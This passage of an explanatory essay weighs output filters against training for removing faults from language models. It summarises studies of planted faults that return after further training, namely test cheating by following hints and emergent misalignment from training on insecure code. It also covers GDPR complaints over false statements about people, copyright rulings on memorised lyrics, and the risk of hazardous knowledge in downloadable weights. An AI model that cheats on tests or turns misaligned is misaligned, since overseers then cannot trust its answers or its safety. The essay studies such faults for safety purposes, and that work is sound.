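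SFT was also more durable than PEARL on Qwen3-4B. Both models had a cheating rate of about 7.5% after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He et al. suggest that SFT does well here because its examples deal directly with the hint. The ranking also depends on the learning rate of the later training. When it was five times as high, all the methods lost much of their effect on cheating by 2,000 examples, and PEARL was no longer reliably the best.

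Every hint in this experiment was also wrong, so a model that ignored all hints would look perfect. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four methods to train two models to give the same answer with and without a hint. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A lasting correction of this kind could make a model worse at listening to users who are right.

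### The broader fault

The second organism had no hint to target, so He and colleagues treated it with 500 general safety questions and answers written by Claude Opus. They then trained it on the insecure code again. The GRPO and PEARL models in the table had a round of SFT first. The last column shows results for a model that had neither the fault nor the treatment.

| Insecure-code examples | SFT | GRPO | PEARL | Original model |
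|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.83% | 3.15% | 1.02% | 1.45% |
| 2,000 | 7.21% | 4.30% | 1.15% | 13.31% |
| 6,000 | 10.48% | 5.52% | 1.42% | 19.11% |
| 18,000 | 14.82% | 6.28% | 1.67% | 26.52% |

The harmful answers came back steadily after SFT but hardly at all after PEARL. GPT-4o-mini provided both the training reward and the final scores, which might have biased the results in PEARL's favour, but three other judge models also rated fewer than 1.5% of PEARL's answers as harmful at every stage. PEARL generates more practice answers than GRPO, so He and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same number. In that comparison, without the round of SFT, 1.50% of GRPO's final answers were harmful, compared with 0.12% of PEARL's.

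That round of SFT kept GRPO from failing on the small model, but it seems to have done harm here. Without it, ordinary GRPO started at 0.25% and reached only 3.22% after 18,000 examples.

Unrelated training didn't bring this fault back. The SFT model's harmful answers fell from 3.62% to 0.88% after training on the reasoning data. The form of the data may explain this. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure did more than a shared topic to restore unlearned material, and worked solutions look much more like the reasoning in the cheating experiment than like a chat about boredom.

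### Return of the old fault or a new lesson

When a fault returns after further training, the model may have learned it from the new examples, as with a relearned fact. The original model in the last table, which He and colleagues call "Base", never had the fault, and its starting scores match those of the untouched GPT-OSS-20B. After training on the same examples, its rate of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 11 for the SFT model.

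So the rise from 3.83% to 14.82% is not, by itself, evidence that the old association survived. It isn't evidence of removal either, because the SFT model had learned from 500 safety examples that the original never saw, and these could easily have hidden the effect of a surviving association.

Another treatment in the study gives limited evidence that the old fault did not make relearning much easier. If it had, the organism's rate of harmful answers should have risen well above the original model's. This treatment trained the organism to recognise its own summaries of news articles, without any safety advice. Harmful answers then rose from 5.23% to 25.68%, staying close to the original model's rate throughout. However, the self-recognition training may also have given some protection.

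The control that would settle the matter is a model that never had the fault but goes through all the same later training, both the treatment and the reactivation. Let $R(N)$ be the rate of the fault after $N$ reactivation examples. The quantity to measure is

$$D = \bigl[R_{\text{treated}}(N) - R_{\text{treated}}(0)\bigr] - \bigl[R_{\text{control}}(N) - R_{\text{control}}(0)\bigr]$$

Suppose both models start at 6%. If the once-faulty model reaches 35% and the control 15%, $D$ is 20 points, and some of the old fault probably remained. If the control instead reaches 34%, the fault is easy to learn. The two models should start at about the same rate, since a model near 0% or 100% has less room to move in one direction.

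The cheating experiment has no such control, nor an untreated model for comparison. The fault does seem to return quickly, after about 16 weight updates (2,000 examples) compared with about 190 to plant it, though each of the 16 used four times as many examples. But He and colleagues report the cheating rate only at the end of planting, so the fault may have appeared just as quickly the first time.

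### What controlled comparisons have found

Gupta and colleagues used four methods to train Gemma 2 2B to resist hints, then fine-tuned it on harmless instruction data. The methods lost between 19% and 45% of their effect. As a partial control, they gave the original model the same fine-tuning, and it also followed hints more often afterwards. After they subtracted that increase, the remaining loss was no larger than the variation between random seeds. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less clear.

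The small rises in cheating that He and colleagues found after unrelated training may have the same explanation. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a related one, that aligned models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour when later training works against the alignment. A model that cheats 5.9% of the time could become more like the original, which followed hints 26.1% of the time, even with no trace of the planted fault left.

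For some capabilities, comparison with a control clearly shows that the old learning remained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the once-bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only one. The best explanation for the gap is that only the once-bilingual model had learned Korean before.

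This result also suggests a remedy, which is to train a new network to copy the outputs of a model that has been through unlearning. When Lee and colleagues did this, the new network relearned the unwanted capability more slowly than the model it copied.

Whether a change survives further training can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, found that unlearned models recovered forgotten handwritten digits less readily than a model retrained without them, but recovered forgotten pictures of celebrities more readily than a model retrained without those.

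For emergent misalignment, the best evidence that a trace survives further training comes from Huang and colleagues. They trained models on bad advice for different lengths of time, trained them on good advice until their behaviour was roughly back to where it started, and then trained them on the bad advice again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the misalignment returned. This is hard to explain if the good advice had erased everything the models learned in the first round. But the last round used the same data as the first, so the models may have retained the wording of the examples as well as the tendency to do harm. The experiment by He and colleagues also reused its original examples.

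Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, shows how to distinguish a retained association from familiarity with its parts. In one training history, a small model learned that the element of an invented entity, Myrorak, is zoridium. A control history included Myrorak and zoridium equally often but never together, and a third paired Myrorak with the wrong element. After further training on other facts, the model learned the right pairing faster if it had learned that pairing before. Earlier training on the wrong pairing gave no such advantage.

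The saving was small, about 18% of the updates needed to learn a new fact, and the model hadn't completely forgotten the old one. For the cheating fault, a similar control would first train on the same questions without the hints, and the reactivation would use new questions.

An apparently durable change needs to be checked as carefully as an apparent return of the old behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The second round of risky advice had little effect, so the model seemed to have become resistant to it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the resistance disappeared.

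## Deciding whether blocking is enough

A filter leaves the association in the weights, and training may leave it there too, so a developer can rarely be certain of removing it. The choice between them therefore depends on how much harm the association can do while it is suppressed. The table compares three cases: a chatbot that keeps mentioning goblins, a chatbot that gets facts about a real person's life wrong, and a downloadable model whose weights contain information on how to make a virus more infectious.

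| | Verbal habit in a hosted product | False statement about a person in a hosted product | Hazardous knowledge in downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the filter? | The developer | The developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Does the fault show in the text? | Yes, as particular words | Yes, but only to someone who knows the facts | Yes, but perhaps only to the person misusing it |
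| What does a miss cost? | A little irritation | One person's reputation | Possibly many lives |
| How soon must a fix be in place? | Within days or weeks | At once | Before release |
| Does anyone have a right to removal? | No | Perhaps, under data protection law | No particular person |
| Is blocking enough? | Usually | As a first step | No |

Some faults don't show in any single answer. If a hiring model rates disabled candidates slightly lower than others, each rejection can look reasonable, and the bias appears only when thousands of decisions are counted. A filter that reads one answer at a time can't detect that kind of fault, so it can't block it.

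### A verbal habit in a hosted product

Blocking is clearly enough for the goblin habit, because the only problem is what users read. A model that is inclined to mention goblins but doesn't do so harms nobody, so the instruction in Codex was a sensible choice for GPT-5.5.

Blocking is less satisfactory if the developer plans to train another model on the output, because a word filter may let the rest of the style through. Blocking also covers only the products in which the developer applies it, not those that customers build on the model with their own prompts. The cause of a habit is worth tracing even when nobody minds the habit itself, because it can be a symptom of something worse. For example, a reward that overvalued mentions of goblins might also have overvalued confident guesses.

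### A false birth date and an invented murder

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong birth date for a public figure. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was the figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). OpenAI had told him it could block data about him, but not the birth date alone. noyb objected that the false date would remain in the system.

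Blocking everything about a person hides true information along with the false, which matters for a public figure, and a filter that matches the name will also affect anyone who shares it. In its answer, OpenAI probably underestimated what a filter can do. When Thaker and colleagues used GPT-4 as a filter, it withheld answers about chosen authors and let through nearly all the others. That filter selected people rather than single facts about them, but a model that can do that could presumably also find and delete a birth date. Deleting the date from the output would still be blocking, so noyb's objection would still apply.

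The model may have learned to link Schrems with the false date, or it may have had no date for him and generated a plausible one. Only in the first case is there a false date to remove. To tell the two apart, a tester could ask for the date many times, in different words and in new conversations, and do the same for invented people with similar names. If the same wrong date kept coming back for Schrems while the dates for the invented people varied, the model had probably learned it. If his dates varied just as much, there would be no particular date to erase, and it would be better to train the model to answer "I don't know".

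noyb's complaint in Norway, filed on 20 March 2025, concerns a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* notes that it gave the right number and gender of his children and the right home town.

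ChatGPT has since stopped telling this story. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes the change to the chatbot's access to the internet. If that is the reason, it's an output-level fix, because a web search puts better text into the prompt without changing the weights. The same model might still invent the murders with search turned off.

The heise article also mentions a journalist whom ChatGPT described as a criminal because it confused him with the people in the court cases he covered. His name had presumably appeared beside descriptions of crimes in many accurate articles, and the model had learned which words go together without learning who did what. Deleting false statements from the training data wouldn't have prevented this, because there may have been none to delete.

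Both complaints rely on the accuracy rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The rule requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A filter meets the requirement to act without delay better than any kind of training. It is less clear whether weights that tend to produce a false date count as inaccurate data and, if they do, whether blocking the date is enough.

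noyb wants the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. But fine-tuning often suppresses an association without removing it, so noyb's own remedy could be open to the objection it made to blocking.

Neither complaint had led to a decision by autumn 2026. In noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian complaint was still pending two years and five months after filing. The group's page on the Norwegian complaint listed it as pending after a year and eight months. Both have reached Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the commission passed the Austrian complaint, which concerns a birth date, to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The commission had become the lead authority on the Norwegian complaint by June 2025.

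### Song lyrics in the weights

Copyright rulings have been clearer about what a model contains. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, Germany's main music rights group, over the lyrics of nine songs. The court's central finding, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, was that the models "4" and "4o" contained the lyrics in their parameters, even if only as probability values. The court treated this as copying, separate from the copying in the chatbot's answers.

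OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and don't store specific pieces of training data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some copyright experts similarly argue that a model holds only scattered information, which it assembles in response to a particular prompt.

That describes the mechanism reasonably well, but it's a weak defence for these songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and Conventus Law reports that very simple prompts, such as a request for the text of a named song, reproduced them. The court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. Unless the chatbot looked the lyrics up, the information had to come from the weights, however scattered it was. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model. Research on editing suggests that nobody could have identified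 it reliably.

A week earlier, the English High Court had reached a different result in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy of its pictures. The court found on the evidence that the weights had never stored such copies (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*) and concluded that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (Sidley, *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*).

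The two findings may be compatible, although The Decoder calls them a direct contradiction. A model can memorise a famous song that appears on thousands of pages and retain no recognisable copy of most of its training data. The Munich court considered nine texts that the models could reproduce, while the High Court considered a different kind of model under a rule about dealing in infringing goods. The legal disagreement would be much sharper if an English court had to rule on a model that reproduced a whole work on request.

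The Getty case also shows that blocking may resolve only part of a dispute. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) reports that, after Stability began blocking certain user inputs, Getty dropped its separate claim about the pictures that users generated. The claim about the weights continued to judgment, because blocking prompts does not change what the weights contain.

If the Munich court is right, a filter can stop the infringing answers but leaves the infringing copy in the model. It could also hide evidence of that copy, because the court inferred the model's contents from its outputs. With a good lyrics filter, OpenAI's models might still have contained the songs while GEMA had no outputs to use as evidence. A rights holder would then need access to the unfiltered model.

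### Appeals and later rulings

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on some of the copyright points, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

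On 31 July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters or other data structures inside the model, and to stop offering that model in Germany. A filter couldn't satisfy the first part of the order. Unlearning might, but Suno would have trouble proving it had worked. The clearest solution would be to train a new model without the six works.

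According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges had expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify some of these questions in a Hungarian case, Like Company v Google. It may not, because on 3 November 2026 one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. His reasons, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), are that there is no evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles and that training isn't an "online use" of them. His opinion isn't binding, and the court had yet to rule when he delivered it.

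Szpunar advised that Google's chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves news articles and reuses them in its answers. Blocking could fully solve that problem. The chatbot retrieves the articles from the web when a user asks a question, so Google could stop retrieving them without changing the model's weights.

### Correcting a fact and removing a copy

The Munich ruling rejects the idea that weights can't contain anything specific, which may seem to support noyb's complaints, but a finding of copying is very different from a duty to correct personal data. Schrems's complaint would end if the model gave his birth date correctly, whereas GEMA's case was stronger the closer the output was to the real lyrics, because the similarity was evidence of a copy. Training a model on many more pages about Schrems might teach it his birth date, but training it on many more pages of lyrics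 would only make it better at reproducing them.

The evidence also differs. GEMA could compare the output with texts that everyone agreed were in the training data. Holmen has no such text, because the murder story was probably never written down before ChatGPT produced it. Finding that a model contains nine well-known songs doesn't establish that a model contains a story it made up. If a model gave the same wrong date every time, the argument that it contains that date would be much closer to GEMA's.

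The Munich court treated copying and falsehood separately. GEMA had also complained that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court dismissed that part of the claim, and MME adds that the alterations didn't intrude seriously enough on the songwriters' professional lives. We can infer little from this about how a court would treat a false accusation of murder, which is far more serious.

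### Hazardous knowledge in downloadable weights

An output filter is a separate program on the developer's servers, not part of the model's weights. When someone downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer, the text does not pass through those servers, so the filter cannot block it.

The developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and a hospital or a school that runs the model may want to use it. A person who wants help with a weapon can leave it out. A licence could require people to use the filter, but the developer would rarely know who had ignored it. The same goes for system prompts and steering vectors. Safety training changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it.

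Downloadable models are also much harder to fix after release. If a tester finds that a hosted model gives dangerous answers, the developer can add a rule to the filter that day. With downloadable weights, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch to it. People who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old version.

So the developer has to build protection into the weights before release, and filtering the training data is the best-supported way to do that. Even that may not be enough, because someone with suitable biology texts could cheaply teach a filtered model the missing material. If the knowledge could contribute to mass deaths and the texts are easy to find, the developer should probably keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service.

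Hosting makes a filter useful again, though attackers can try more than once. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A host can look for repeated attempts and close the account long before the hundredth, but nobody can do that for a model running on a private computer.

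### Using a filter and training together

The developer of a hosted product can use both a filter and training. A filter can go live the same day, which matters to someone in Holmen's position, and training can follow in the next version of the model. Each also handles cases that the other misses. A filter can catch a particular phone number whatever the prompt, even one that nobody thought of during training. Training can make a stereotype rarer in wordings that the filter wouldn't recognise.

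The benefit of combining an output filter with training is easy to overestimate. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 bad answers in every million, most of them plainly worded and the rest disguised. The filter catches 95% of the plain ones and 20% of the disguised ones, while training prevents 98% of the plain ones and 30% of the disguised ones.

| Bad answers that reach users | No remedy | Filter only | Training only | Both |
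|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 45 | 18 | 1 |
| Disguised | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 88 | 57 |

The filter misses 57 of the 88 bad answers that remain after training, because most of them are disguised and the filter is bad at catching disguised answers too. When used alone, the filter misses 12.5% of bad answers, and at that rate it would have missed only 11 of the 88.

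Training and filtering miss the same bad answers most often when the developer uses one classifier both to score answers in training and to filter them afterwards. Training then doesn't penalise the bad answers that the classifier wrongly accepts, and the filter lets those same answers through. Two classifiers trained on different data, or a classifier and a human check on a sample of answers, should miss fewer of the same answers.

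A filter can also hide a failure in training. If the developer tests the model only with the filter on, a fault that returns after the next round of fine-tuning may go unnoticed because the filter catches it. The developer should test each new version with the filter off, and count how often the filter blocks an answer in normal use. A sudden rise after an update suggests that the old behaviour is back. If the count stays near zero through several updates and the unfiltered tests don't show the fault, the developer can consider removing the filter, since most of the few answers it still blocks are probably good ones.
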